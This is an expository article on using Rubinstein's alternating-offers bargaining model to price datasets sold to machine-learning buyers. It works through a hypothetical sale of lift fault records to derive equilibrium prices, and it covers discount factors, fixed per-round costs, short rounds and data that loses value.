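# Pricing data by alternating-offers bargaining: Rubinstein's model applied to sellers and machine-learning buyers

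## A data sale as a bargaining problem

Alternating-offers bargaining is a game-theory model of negotiation in which two parties take turns proposing how to divide a gain that neither can get without the other. Both lose something with every round that passes without agreement. The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard version in 1982, in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. He proved that, under certain conditions, two rational parties will agree on one particular division, which depends on how patient each of them is and who makes the first offer. Researchers have since used his formula, or related bargaining schemes, to price datasets, privacy-protected records, trained models and features (the input variables that one company contributes to another's model).

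### Why data buyers and sellers negotiate

Most goods have a going price because many people buy the same thing, but training data mostly has none. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, documented deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that the parties mostly negotiate each deal one to one, on terms that depend on the type of data, the buyer's situation and the state of the law. Their examples range from $5,000 for the rights to a single book to more than $250 million over five years for OpenAI's licence from News Corp.

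One reason is that there are few large buyers. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly known deals. OpenAI was the buyer in 24, Google in six and Perplexity in three, and in 57 of the 73 the parties did not disclose the price. A publisher with an archive to sell therefore has few possible customers and very little to compare their offers with. Publicly known deals probably overrepresent famous names, so the list is only a rough guide to how concentrated the trade is.

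Smaller business datasets have many more sellers, but fixed prices are scarce there too. In *Understanding the Price of Data in Commercial Data Marketplaces*, Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris (2023) gathered listings for some 215,000 data products from ten marketplaces and thirty individual providers. Most products were either free or had no fixed price and were open to direct negotiation. Of the 11,823 paid products, 4,162 had a clear price. Among those offered for a single payment, the median price was $2,176 and the highest was $500,000.

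The nature of data explains much of this. Azcoitia and colleagues observe that two litres of petrol will take two similar cars about equally far, but two datasets of equal size can hold very different amounts of usable information. The same information can be very valuable to one service and nearly worthless to another, and one service may use it a thousand times as intensely as the next. Its value also depends on what the buyer already holds, so a company with ten years of similar records gains little from an eleventh. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Data Markets* that data products combine high fixed costs with a copying cost close to zero, so a seller has no meaningful unit cost to which it could add a margin.

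A seller can also post a price or hold an auction. A posted price, which buyers either accept or refuse, suits cheap, standard items such as music tracks at €0.30 to €2 each. In an auction, rival buyers push the price up, and under some designs each bidder does best by bidding its true value. But a seller can copy data at will, so buyers have reason to outbid each other only if the seller limits the number of copies. When one seller faces one serious buyer and neither can dictate terms, they are left to bargain.

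### The gain and its two limits

In a hypothetical sale, a company that services lifts holds eight years of fault records, and a second company wants to use them to train a model that predicts breakdowns. The *buyer's value*, v, is the most that the data is worth to the buyer, here 800 in any unit of money. The *reserve price*, c, is the lowest price the seller would accept, here 300. The *surplus*, v − c = 500, is the gain from trade. At a price p, the seller gains p − 300 and the buyer gains 800 − p. These gains always add up to 500, so the price determines only how the surplus is divided.

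The seller's cost c includes only the costs and losses that the sale causes. Suppose the lift company would spend 80 on removing customers' names and addresses, 60 on lawyers and 20 on delivering the files and answering questions, and expects to lose 140 in business because the buyer may use the records to compete with it. Then c is 300. Suppose it also spent 2,000 over the eight years on sensors and technicians' time. This money is a *sunk cost* and is left out of c because it is gone whether or not the sale takes place. At a price of 500, the seller is 200 better off than without a deal, whatever it spent earlier. If it holds out for 2,000 to recover that spending, it sells nothing, because the data is worth only 800 to the buyer.

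Collection costs do matter earlier, when a company decides whether to start collecting. Zhang and colleagues warn that cost-based pricing and competition tend to drive the price of data products down to the cost of one more copy, which leaves sellers unable to recover their investment. Collection costs also matter when a buyer commissions data that does not exist yet, such as custom video footage or problems written by experts. The seller then incurs the collection cost because of the sale, so the cost counts towards c until the seller has spent the money. A seller who begins collecting before agreeing a price turns that cost into a sunk one and lowers its own reserve price during the negotiation.

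Any price between 300 and 800 leaves both companies better off than no deal, but the seller gains 10 at a price of 310 and 490 at a price of 790. Knowing c and v is therefore not enough to determine the price.

Rubinstein's model adds time, measured in rounds. A *round* is one proposal and the answer to it. A party's *discount factor* is the fraction of its value that a gain keeps for that party if it arrives one round later, so a more patient party has a higher discount factor. Suppose the seller's is δ_s = 0.9 and the buyer's is δ_b = 0.8, perhaps because the buyer has a product to launch and is less patient. A gain of 100 that arrives one round late is then worth 90 today to the seller and 80 to the buyer. If it arrives two rounds late, it is worth 81 and 64. In general, a gain g that arrives t rounds late is worth δ^t × g today.

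### The problem before 1982

Economists have long known that two isolated traders pose a problem that a market does not. Edgeworth (1881) wrote in *Mathematical Psychics* that "Contract without competition is indeterminate." His example was Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday, trading wages for labour. The two men will keep adjusting their bargain until no change would benefit both. They could reach that point at any of a whole line of settlements, which Edgeworth named the contract-curve. Moving along the curve helps one man at the other's expense, so their interests don't determine which settlement they will choose. In the lift-records sale, the line is the range of prices from 300 to 800. Edgeworth thought that such situations lead to deadlock and concealment, since each side benefits from finding out the other's limit while hiding its own. He argued that perfect competition removes both problems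 and makes the terms determinate.

For decades the usual answer was that the outcome must depend on "bargaining ability", which nobody defined precisely. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, note that even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, left the matter to the players' psychology.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) instead asks what properties a reasonable deal should have, without modelling the haggling. It assumes two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences. The deal should be efficient, meaning that no other available deal is better for both. If the situation is symmetric, the two should gain equally. And if they would choose a certain deal from a large set, they should still choose it when some of the other deals are removed. Nash proved that the only rule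 meeting these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two people's gains.

When both sides value money in proportion to its amount, Nash's solution splits the money gain equally. For the lift records, the product (p − 300) × (800 − p) is largest at p = 550, where each side gains 250 and the product is 62,500, compared with 60,000 at p = 600. The solution gives a definite price but no account of how the parties would reach it, and because Nash assumed equal skill, an impatient buyer pays the same as a patient one.

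From 1967 on, the Swedish economist Ingolf Ståhl brought haggling back into the analysis by studying alternating offers with a fixed last round. Such a game can be solved by reasoning backwards from the end. Suppose there are two rounds and the seller of the lift records speaks first. In the second round the buyer offers 300, and the seller accepts because no later round follows, so the buyer gets the entire gain of 500. In the first round, the prospect of that gain is worth 0.8 × 500 = 400 to the buyer. The seller therefore asks for a price of 400, which gives the buyer a gain of exactly 400 and leaves the seller a gain of 100.

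If a third round is added, the seller makes the last proposal and would take all 500. That is worth 450 to the seller one round earlier, so the buyer would have to offer 750 and would keep 50. Those 50 are worth 40 to the buyer in the first round, so the seller can ask for 760, up from 400 with two rounds. Each further round changes the price by less (it is 472 with four rounds and 731 with five), but in short negotiations the price depends mostly on which round is the last. If neither side loses anything by waiting, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) show in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that whoever makes the last proposal gets the whole surplus, however many rounds there are. This is a problem for a theory of data prices, because companies that negotiate over a licence seldom know which round will be their last.

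### Rubinstein's procedure and assumptions

Rubinstein's model removes the limit on the number of rounds. The two parties take turns proposing a division. The party receiving a proposal either accepts it, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes the next proposal one round later. Neither party is bound by its earlier offers, and they could in principle disagree forever, in which case neither gains anything.

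Rubinstein assumes that each party wants a larger share and wants it sooner. He also assumes that only the length of a delay matters, so a party that prefers 200 now to 230 next round would also prefer 200 in ten rounds to 230 in eleven. Preferences have no sudden jumps, and the more a party stands to get, the more compensation it requires for waiting. Constant discount factors such as 0.9 and 0.8 satisfy all these assumptions, and nearly everybody uses them.

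The model also assumes that each side knows the other's limits and patience, which is the hardest of its conditions to accept for data. A buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, but examining it lets the buyer copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. A buyer may well not know its own v when the talks begin, let alone the seller's c.

Rubinstein asked what agreement two rational parties would reach, and he kept this separate from what agreement people do reach and what agreement would be just. The answers can differ widely. Osborne and Rubinstein report that 19,000 students answered a question about dividing $100 with a stranger who could only accept or refuse. A rational proposer who cares only about money would offer next to nothing, but about half of the students proposed an equal split, and only about 11% offered $0 or $1. Jia and colleagues object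 on grounds of fairness that the people who created the data received almost none of the $677.3 million in disclosed payments from the deals on their list. They may be right, but Rubinstein's formula can't settle the question, because it divides the surplus only between the two bargaining parties, and the writers and photographers whose work is for sale are usually not among them.

### An empty threat

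To predict what rational parties do, one needs a definition of a stable pair of strategies. A *strategy* is a complete plan: it fixes what a party will do after every possible course of the negotiation, including courses that the plan itself would never lead to. A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither party can do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. (The idea is Nash's too, but it is separate from his rule about the product of gains.)

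This definition is too weak for bargaining. Suppose the buyer of the lift records announces that it will never pay more than 301. It offers 301 whenever it proposes and refuses any higher price, while the seller asks for 301 and accepts 301 or more. The seller gains 1 and the buyer gains 499. Neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the seller asks for more, the buyer refuses, and the seller ends up with the same gain of 1 later or with nothing. If the buyer offers less, the seller refuses. The two strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium. The same construction works for every price from 300 to 800, so Nash equilibrium, like Edgeworth's analysis, doesn't determine which of these prices the two will agree on.

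The buyer's threat is not credible. If the seller ignores the announcement and asks for 350, the buyer gains 450 by accepting. If it refuses, as its strategy requires, it will buy at 301 in the next round and gain 499, but the delay reduces the value of that gain to 0.8 × 499 = 399.2, about 51 less than it would get by accepting. A rational buyer therefore accepts, and a seller who understands this has no reason to fear the announcement. Nash equilibrium does not rule out the threat because it requires the strategies to be optimal only from the start of the game, when nobody expects the seller to ask for 350.

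*Subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a concept that the economist Reinhard Selten introduced, closes the gap. It requires the two strategies to be best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. The buyer's plan to refuse 350 fails this test, and so does a seller's vow never to take less than 799. If the buyer offers 750, the seller can gain 450 now or 499 a round later, which is worth 449.1 to it now. The threat fails only narrowly because the seller is more patient than the buyer and loses less by waiting, which is the first sign that patience leads to a larger share.

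This assumes that the buyer can change its mind. If it could bind itself, for example by signing a contract with a ruinous penalty for paying more than 301, its threat would be credible and the seller would do well to take the 1. Binmore and colleagues follow Thomas Schelling in doubting that bargainers can often make such commitments, and they leave them out of the model. In an actual negotiation, a purchasing department's budget cap may be such a commitment, but it is a weak one if the finance director can lift it with an email.

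Subgame perfection alone does not guarantee a unique division of the surplus. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a game with no last round in which only one party makes proposals and neither party loses anything by waiting. Every division of the surplus is then a subgame-perfect outcome, and so is endless disagreement. The buyer's threat to hold out for 301 was not credible because waiting a round reduces the buyer's gain by a fifth. Rubinstein proved that when the parties alternate offers and both lose by waiting, exactly one division is a subgame-perfect outcome, and they agree on it in the first round.

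## Computing the price from alternating offers

Rubinstein's theorem picks out a single price for the lift records, which is 657.14 if the seller makes the first offer and 621.43 if the buyer does. These prices are easiest to understand by starting with negotiations that have a last round and then letting the number of rounds grow.

### Working back from the last round

Economists call reasoning back from the last round *backward induction*. The final proposal is an ultimatum, which wins its proposer the whole surplus of 500. In every earlier round the proposer must leave the other side as much as a refusal would be worth to it, and keeps the rest. With five rounds and the seller speaking first, the calculation runs like this:

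| Round | Proposer | What the other side must get | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Seller | 0 | 500 | 0 | 800 |
| 4 | Buyer | 0.9 × 500 = 450 | 450 | 50 | 750 |
| 3 | Seller | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 460 | 40 | 760 |
| 2 | Buyer | 0.9 × 460 = 414 | 414 | 86 | 714 |
| 1 | Seller | 0.8 × 86 = 68.8 | 431.2 | 68.8 | 731.2 |

The parties agree on 731.2 in round 1 and never reach the other four rounds. Game Theory 101's *Alternating Offers*, a lecture that solves a four-offer game, explains that both sides agree immediately because they know they would reach some deal later, and they can make an equivalent deal today and avoid the loss from waiting.

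The buyer is assumed to accept 731.2, although it is indifferent between accepting and refusing. Osborne (2018) justifies this assumption in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides, using a two-round game. For the lift records, this is the game in which the seller asks for 400. Suppose the buyer refused 400 but accepted any lower price. The seller would then have no best price, because it could always do better by asking for a price closer to 400, such as 399.99 instead of 399.9. In an equilibrium each strategy must be a best reply, so the buyer must accept when it is indifferent.

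If there are four rounds, the buyer makes the last offer, which would be 300. In round 3 the seller must leave the buyer 400 and keeps 100. In round 2 the buyer must leave the seller 90 and keeps 410. In round 1 the seller must leave the buyer 0.8 × 410 = 328, so the price is 472.

The price is high when the number of rounds is odd (800, 760, 731.2), because the seller then has the last word, and low when it is even (400, 472). The swings get smaller because the final ultimatum affects the opening price only through the discounting in all the rounds between. If the seller gains g in a game of some length, then in a game two rounds longer it gains

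500 − 0.8 × (500 − 0.9 × g) = 100 + 0.72 × g.

Every two rounds therefore multiply any difference in g by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The price is 643.77 with 20 rounds and 662.49 with 21. With 40 and 41 rounds it is 656.64 and 657.34, so by then it hardly matters who makes the last offer. The rule leaves g unchanged at 100 / 0.28 = 357.14, which corresponds to a price of 657.14.

Each of these games has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Finite Horizon Bilateral Bargaining (Stahl)*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, states this for any number of rounds when both sides have the same discount factor.

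### Bounding the best and worst outcomes

Backward induction starts from the last round, so it cannot be applied directly to a game without one. An obvious candidate for the equilibrium price is 657.14, the limit of the prices in the finite games. Binmore and colleagues report that if the unlimited game has a single equilibrium outcome, it must be this limit. But an unlimited game could also have equilibria unlike those of any finite game. For instance, the buyer might respond to an excessive opening price by offering less in every later round.

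One approach is to guess the form of the equilibrium. Osborne supposes that each side always makes the same proposal and accepts any offer that meets a fixed minimum, then solves for the proposals that make this an equilibrium. Battigalli (2023), in *Bargaining with Alternating Offers*, takes a candidate from the two-round game and then verifies it. Both methods find an equilibrium but don't rule out others.

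Rubinstein's proof rules them out but is hard to follow. Rasmusen (2001) attributes the difficulty to its generality, since it covers every kind of delay cost that fits the assumptions. Shaked and Sutton (1984) give a shorter proof in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, which studies a firm that bargains with its workers but can, with some friction, switch to others. Their proof works out the best and worst results each side could possibly get, without looking for strategies.

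Let H_s and L_s be the upper and lower limits of the seller's gain across all subgame-perfect equilibria of the game that the seller opens. Let H_b and L_b be the corresponding limits of the buyer's gain in the game that the buyer opens. A party that refuses an offer in effect opens a new game one round later, so these four limits constrain each other.

1. If the buyer refuses the seller's offer, it gains at most H_b one round later, which is worth 0.8 × H_b now. It accepts anything better than that, so the seller can count on the rest: L_s ≥ 500 − 0.8 × H_b.
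2. If the seller refuses the buyer's offer, it gains at least L_s one round later, which is worth 0.9 × L_s now. The buyer cannot keep more than what remains: H_b ≤ 500 − 0.9 × L_s.
3. Together these give L_s ≥ 500 − 0.8 × (500 − 0.9 × L_s) = 100 + 0.72 × L_s, and therefore L_s ≥ 357.14.
4. The same two steps with "highest" and "lowest" exchanged give H_s ≤ 100 + 0.72 × H_s, and therefore H_s ≤ 357.14.

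The seller's lowest gain is thus at least 357.14 and its highest is at most 357.14, so it gains exactly that in every equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the buyer gains exactly 500 − 0.9 × 357.14 = 178.57 whenever it makes the first offer.

Tightening the bounds in this proof step by step reproduces the results of the finite games. Nobody can gain more than 500, so the buyer's gain as proposer is at most 500 and the seller is sure of at least 100. The buyer can then gain at most 410, so the seller is sure of at least 172. The upper bound on the seller's gain falls from 500 to 460 and then to 431.2. The lower bounds come from the even-numbered games and the upper bounds from the odd-numbered ones, and both converge to 357.14.

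### Checking that no deviation pays

The bounds prove that the opening seller has at most one equilibrium gain. They do not prove that an equilibrium exists, so we still need to construct one. In the candidate equilibrium, the seller always asks for 657.14 and accepts any offer of 621.43 or more. The buyer always offers 621.43 and accepts any price up to 657.14.

Neither side gains by departing from this plan once and then returning to it. If the seller asks for less than 657.14, the buyer accepts and the seller receives less than it could have. If the seller asks for more, the buyer refuses and offers 621.43, which the seller accepts. The seller then gains 321.43 one round late, which is worth 289.29 to it, compared with 357.14 for following the plan. If the buyer offers more than 621.43, it pays more than it needed to. If the buyer offers less, the seller refuses and the buyer pays 657.14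 a round later. The buyer's gain of 142.86 is then worth 114.29 to it, compared with 178.57 for following the plan.

The responses also pass the test. A buyer that refuses a price will pay 621.43 in the next round and gain 178.57, which is worth 142.86 now. At a price of 640 it gains 160 by accepting, so it should accept. At 670 it would gain only 130, so it should refuse. At 657.14, accepting and refusing are both worth 142.86. A seller that refuses an offer will gain 357.14 a round later, which is worth 321.43 now, the same as it would gain by accepting 621.43.

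This covers only single departures from the plan, but a party could also plan a long series of them. In any finite series, the last departure does not benefit the party by itself, so the party can drop it without loss. It can then drop the one before, and so on until none is left. Osborne warns that checking only single departures can fail in games without an end. It works here because endless disagreement is the worst outcome for both sides, so neither can gain by departing from the plan forever.

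### Why they agree at once

In equilibrium the buyer must accept the first offer, a price of 657.14, even though it is indifferent between accepting and refusing. If it refused, the seller would gain 321.43 a round later, which is worth 289.29 today. But the seller gains 357.14 in every equilibrium, so no equilibrium can include that refusal. Agreement must also be immediate, because the two gains, 357.14 and 142.86, add up to the full 500, and any delay would have reduced that total.

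Osborne's intuition is that if two parties were going to agree on a price next month, both would prefer the same price today, and they should notice this if they know everything about each other. He points out that some variants of the model have equilibria with delay despite full knowledge, so the intuition is not a proof. Actual negotiations often drag on, and the usual explanation is that the parties hide their limits from each other.

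The equilibrium strategies do not depend on past offers. If the seller has asked for 750 nine times in a row, the buyer still expects it to ask for 657.14 the tenth time. Binmore and colleagues think this is too much to assume at the outset, because nothing one party does can then change what the other believes. The proof from bounds avoids this assumption by allowing strategies that depend on past offers, and none of them leads to a different division in equilibrium. A real buyer would probably conclude after nine such requests that it had misjudged the seller, but this cannot happen in the model, where each side knows the other's limits and patience.

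### The two price formulas

Replacing the numbers in step 3 with symbols gives the general result. If the seller opens, the price is

P = c + (v − c) × (1 − δ_b) / (1 − δ_s × δ_b).

For the lift records this is 300 + 500 × 0.2 / 0.28 = 657.14. If the buyer opens, it has to leave the seller only what the seller would get by waiting a round and proposing, so the seller's gain falls by the factor δ_s:

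P = c + (v − c) × δ_s × (1 − δ_b) / (1 − δ_s × δ_b).

This is 300 + 500 × 0.18 / 0.28 = 621.43. Making the first offer is therefore worth 35.71 to either company. When both sides are equally patient, with a common discount factor δ, the company that opens gets 1 / (1 + δ) of the surplus, which is always more than half. If both factors are 0.9, the price is 563.16 when the seller opens and 536.84 when the buyer does, equally far from Nash's 550. The advantage shrinks toward zero as both factors approach 1, as they do when rounds are very short.

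Patience matters more than making the first offer in this example. If the buyer raised its discount factor from 0.8 to 0.9, perhaps by postponing its product launch, the price when the seller opens would fall by 94, from 657.14 to 563.16. If the seller's factor rose from 0.9 to 0.95 instead, the price would rise to 716.67, and at 0.99 it would be 780.77. A party that loses almost nothing by waiting gets almost the whole surplus, provided the other side's factor stays the same.

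Comparing what each side loses from a round of delay helps explain the formula. A seller that could sell at 657.14 next round will accept 35.71 less now, because waiting would reduce its gain of 357.14 by a tenth. A buyer that could buy at 621.43 next round will pay 35.71 more now, because waiting would reduce its gain of 178.57 by a fifth. The two concessions are equal only at this pair of prices. At higher prices, the seller would lose more from a delay and the buyer less, so the seller would concede more than the buyer and the price would fall.

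An error in the buyer's value v changes the computed price more than an equal error in the seller's cost c. An opening seller gets 71.4% of the surplus here, so overestimating v by 100 raises the price by about 71. Overestimating c by 100 raises it by only about 29, because a higher cost also shrinks the surplus. With these discount factors, a seller should spend more effort on finding out what the records are worth to the buyer than on refining its own cost estimate. If the buyer were much more patient than the seller, the seller's share would fall below half and the cost estimate would matter more.

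### A fixed cost for every round

Discount factors suit losses from delay that grow with the surplus, such as months of revenue lost when a product is late. Other costs of delay, such as lawyers' fees and negotiators' salaries, are the same whatever the price. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, also solved this case, in which each side pays a fixed amount per round and the surplus keeps its value. If the side that makes the first offer has the lower cost per round, it takes the entire surplus. If it has the higher cost, it gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost for one round.

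A difference of 1 in the cost of a round can decide who gets nearly all of a surplus of 500. Suppose a round costs the seller 5 and the buyer 4, and the seller makes the first offer. The seller then gains 4, and the price is 304. If the costs are swapped, the seller gains all 500, and the price is 800.

The reason is that the price keeps falling as we work backward from later rounds. When the seller proposes, it can ask for 4 more than the price it expects next round, because the buyer will pay that much to avoid another meeting. When the buyer proposes, it can offer 5 less than the price it expects next round. Going back two rounds therefore lowers the price by 1, and with no limit on the number of rounds, the price falls until the buyer offers 300. The seller can then ask for at most 304. With discount factors, the seller's cost of waiting falls as its gain falls, and the price stops falling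 when both sides would give up the same amount to avoid another round. With fixed costs, the seller loses 5 per round whether it stands to gain 400 or 10, so these amounts never become equal.

A finite version of the game shows how much reasoning this result requires of the parties. If there are five rounds and the seller makes the last offer, the opening price is 798. The opening price doesn't fall to 304 until the game has 993 rounds, and two companies that played all of them would spend 8,928 on meetings. They settle in round 1 instead, but both must follow the reasoning through all 993 steps and trust each other to do the same.

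The result is also fragile. If both sides have a discount factor of 0.99 on top of the fixed costs of 5 and 4, the price is about 504, because even this slight discounting keeps the price from sliding to an extreme. Most real delays involve both kinds of loss, so the all-or-nothing prediction is a poor basis for a quote, though the side with lower meeting costs still has an advantage.

When both sides have the same cost per round, the model no longer gives a single price. If a round costs each side 5, the concessions are equal at every price, so the price never starts to slide. Rubinstein (2004) sets an exercise in *Introduction to Game Theory for Law and Philosophy Students* to prove that every division giving the opener at least the cost of one round is then a subgame-perfect outcome. For the lift records, that means any price from 305 to 800. Binmore and colleagues add that if the common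 cost is at most a third of the surplus, some of these equilibria include refused offers and delay, so even two rational companies with full knowledge of each other could waste money on bargaining. They also say that the delay need not disappear when the rounds become very short.

The equilibrium can also fail to be unique with discount factors. Binmore and colleagues show that if two people divide a dollar in whole cents and both have discount factors above 0.99, every division is a possible equilibrium outcome. A round's delay costs each of them less than a cent, so either can credibly refuse to concede a cent. They think this problem should seldom arise, because people usually perceive differences in money more finely than differences in patience. But it might arise in licensing talks, where the parties tend to think in round numbers. If the lift companies discussed prices only in steps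 of 50 and both had a discount factor of 0.95, a round's delay would cost either of them at most 25. Each could then credibly refuse to move by a single step, and every price on their scale from 300 to 800 would be an equilibrium outcome.

The theorem also covers only two parties. A third may have to consent, for example a manufacturer that co-owns the fault records. Osborne notes that every possible agreement is then the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. Only one of these equilibria has each party always making the same offer and responding by the same rule, but he doubts that this is necessarily the right one to choose.

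### Errors to look for

By the theorem, 657.14 is the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium price. It is not the unique Nash equilibrium price, because every price from 300 to 800 is a Nash equilibrium outcome.

It is also easy to swap the discount factors, because the numerator of the opener's share contains the other side's factor. If they are swapped when the seller opens, the formula gives 300 + 500 × 0.1 / 0.28 = 478.57, and the price falls as the buyer becomes less patient, when it should rise. Setting δ_b to zero is a quick test. A later deal is then worth nothing to the buyer, who has to accept any price up to the buyer's value for the data, so the correct formula gives 800, while the swapped one gives 350.

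A related mistake is to assume that the formula always gives the seller's share. In the usual notation, party 1 is whoever makes the first offer, and that party's share is (1 − δ_2) / (1 − δ_1 × δ_2), not (1 − δ_1) / (1 − δ_1 × δ_2). The formula therefore gives the seller's share only when the seller opens. When the buyer opens, it gives the buyer's share, here 35.7%, and the price is 800 minus the buyer's gain of 178.57.

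The seller's share applies to the surplus, not the buyer's whole value. Taking 71.4% of 800 gives 571.43, which is about 86 too low but looks reasonable because it lies between the seller's cost of 300 and the buyer's value of 800. The error is easier to notice when the buyer is the more patient side. With δ_s = 0.8 and δ_b = 0.9, a seller who makes the first offer gets a 35.7% share, and 35.7% of 800 is 285.71, which is below the seller's cost. The correct price is 478.57.

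## Setting the discount factors and accounting for alternatives

The discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 in the lift-records sale were assumptions. To estimate such factors, it is easiest to start with a rate of loss per month or year, because the length of a round depends on how quickly the parties answer each other. If a gain loses value at rate r and a round has length Δ, the discount factor is

δ = exp(−rΔ).

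The formula is exponential because the loss at each moment applies only to the value that remains. Solving for r gives r = −ln(δ) / Δ. If a round lasts a month, the seller of the lift records has r_s = 0.105 per month and the buyer has r_b = 0.223 per month.

A company can find its own rate by asking what gain today would be as good as a gain of 100 next month. An answer of 80 means a factor of 0.8. The question concerns the company's gain from the deal, so a buyer who would lose 5% of its revenue by waiting may lose a much larger fraction of its gain. (One published pricing rule derives the factors from the quality of the data instead.)

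### What makes delay costly

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, traces impatience to a party's wealth and the market interest rate. The interest rate explains little of most companies' impatience. A company that borrows at 12% a year loses about 1% of a gain by waiting a month, which makes its monthly factor 0.99. With the example's monthly factors of 0.9 for the seller and 0.8 for the buyer, a gain that arrives a year late keeps only 28% and 7% of its value, respectively. These factors therefore suit a seller that is short of cash and a buyer with an approaching launch date.

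Delay probably hurts a buyer most by disrupting its training schedule. If the buyer has reserved computing capacity from 1 June, each week without the data after that date may mean paying for idle machines. But if the training run will start on 1 June with or without the data, the loss comes all at once. A constant rate of loss describes this case badly, and the negotiation is closer to a game with a known last round, where it matters a great deal who makes the final offer.

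Delay also reduces the gain from a deal because a competitor may release a similar product first, or someone may publish a comparable dataset for free. Fault records become less useful as new lift models replace the ones they describe. When several causes each reduce the gain at a constant rate, the rates add up, so a party with monthly rates of 0.01 for financing and 0.05 for ageing records has a total rate of 0.06.

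A party can also change its own rate. Muthoo's examples are a union that builds up a strike fund and a firm that stockpiles finished goods before wage talks. A data buyer might arrange a later training slot or find other data to train on first. Muthoo notes that such preparations cost money, and that a party should weigh this cost against the better deal it expects.

### Very short rounds

Two companies that negotiate by email can exchange several offers a week, so a month is too long for a round. Binmore and colleagues argue for studying very short rounds on the grounds that a party that has just refused an offer would want to reply at once. The rates of loss stay the same, but each round now costs less:

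| Length of a round | Seller's factor | Buyer's factor | Price if the seller opens | Price if the buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.900 | 0.800 | 657.14 | 621.43 |
| 1/2 month | 0.949 | 0.894 | 648.49 | 630.61 |
| 1/10 month | 0.990 | 0.978 | 641.42 | 637.84 |
| Approaching zero | 1 | 1 | 639.64 | 639.64 |

The advantage of making the first offer disappears, but the advantage of patience remains. For a small Δ, 1 − δ_b is close to r_b × Δ, and 1 − δ_s × δ_b is close to (r_s + r_b) × Δ. The length of the round cancels, and the seller's share of the surplus tends to

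r_b / (r_s + r_b) = 0.223 / 0.3285 = 0.679.

At this division, a short delay costs both sides the same amount. The seller loses 0.105 × 339.64 = 35.8 a month, and the buyer loses 0.223 × 160.36 = 35.8 a month.

The formula makes estimation easier because only the ratio of the two rates matters. Suppose financing is the only cost of delay, at 6% a year for the seller and 12% for the buyer. The seller then gets two thirds of the surplus and the price is 633.33, close to the price in the running example, although delay costs far less here. But a week's delay would cost the seller only about 0.4 out of a gain of 333, and probably few negotiators would give way over so little. The prediction is more trustworthy when delay costs enough for both sides to notice.

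### The link to Nash's solution

The short-round price is also an *asymmetric Nash solution*, the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, each raised to an exponent that represents that party's bargaining power. Here the exponents are 1/r_s for the seller and 1/r_b for the buyer, so a party that loses value half as fast as the other has twice the bargaining power.

To see why, let x be the seller's gain when the seller proposes and y its gain when the buyer proposes. Each proposal leaves the other side indifferent between accepting and waiting a round, so

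y = δ_s × x and 500 − x = δ_b × (500 − y).

Now raise the first equation to the power 1/r_s and the second to the power 1/r_b. Both discount factors turn into the same number, exp(−Δ), which cancels when the equations are combined:

x^(1/r_s) × (500 − x)^(1/r_b) = y^(1/r_s) × (500 − y)^(1/r_b).

The two proposals therefore give the same product. This product has a single peak, which lies between x and y, and both converge to it as the rounds get shorter. If we scale the powers to add up to one, they are 0.679 and 0.321. With these powers, the product is 266.2 at both monthly proposals (657.14 and 621.43) and reaches its maximum of 267.0 at 639.64. If the rates are equal, the powers are equal too, and the price is 550, as in Nash's solution.

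Binmore and colleagues warn against overinterpreting these powers, because they depend on how gains are measured. A seller that ranks delayed gains by g × 0.9^t would rank them in the same order by g^2.12 × 0.8^t. If the seller's gains are measured on the second scale, both parties have a discount factor of 0.8 and equal power, but the price is still 639.64. Saying that the seller has 68% of the bargaining power is therefore meaningful only if both parties' gains are measured in money.

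### Data that loses value

Suppose ageing takes 5% off the surplus every month. The seller's factor falls to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and the buyer's to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. With monthly rounds and the seller making the first offer, the price is

300 + 500 × 0.24 / 0.3502 = 642.66,

compared with 657.14 without ageing. Both sides lose the same extra 5%, but this does more harm to the seller's position, which depended on its greater patience. Ageing adds 0.051 to both rates, so the buyer's rate is now only 1.75 times the seller's, down from 2.12 times. With very short rounds the price falls from 639.64 to 618.31.

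A loss of 5% of the surplus is smaller than a loss of 5% of the data's value. Suppose the buyer's value starts at 800 and falls by 5% a month, while the seller's reserve price stays at 300. In the first month the buyer's value falls to 760, and the surplus falls by 8%, from 500 to 460. The percentage loss in surplus grows every month, so no constant discount factor describes it. After 20 months the data is worth less than 300 to the buyer, and no surplus is left. Because the sale has a last useful date, backward induction still works, and it gives an opening price of 634.64. Binmore and colleagues describe a more general method for a shrinking surplus, which ends the game at later and later dates and finds the outcomes that remain possible under every cutoff.

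Very fast ageing can raise the price again. If half of the surplus disappears every month, as it might with traffic or market data, a seller that makes the first offer can ask for 665.85, while a buyer that makes the first offer needs to offer only 464.63. The first offer is nearly an ultimatum because refusing it destroys so much of the surplus. Monthly rounds would be much too slow for such data, and both companies would have good reason to answer faster.

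### The risk that talks break down

Parties that lose nothing by waiting may still be in a hurry, because something could end the negotiation. A regulator could forbid the transfer, or the buyer's board could cancel the project. In Muthoo's example, two firms are dividing the returns from a new technology when an outsider discovers a better one. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, analysed two versions of alternating offers, one in which impatience drives agreement and one in which the risk of breakdown does. Each has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, which approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes very small. The two versions require different measures of gain and different assumptions about what happens without a deal.

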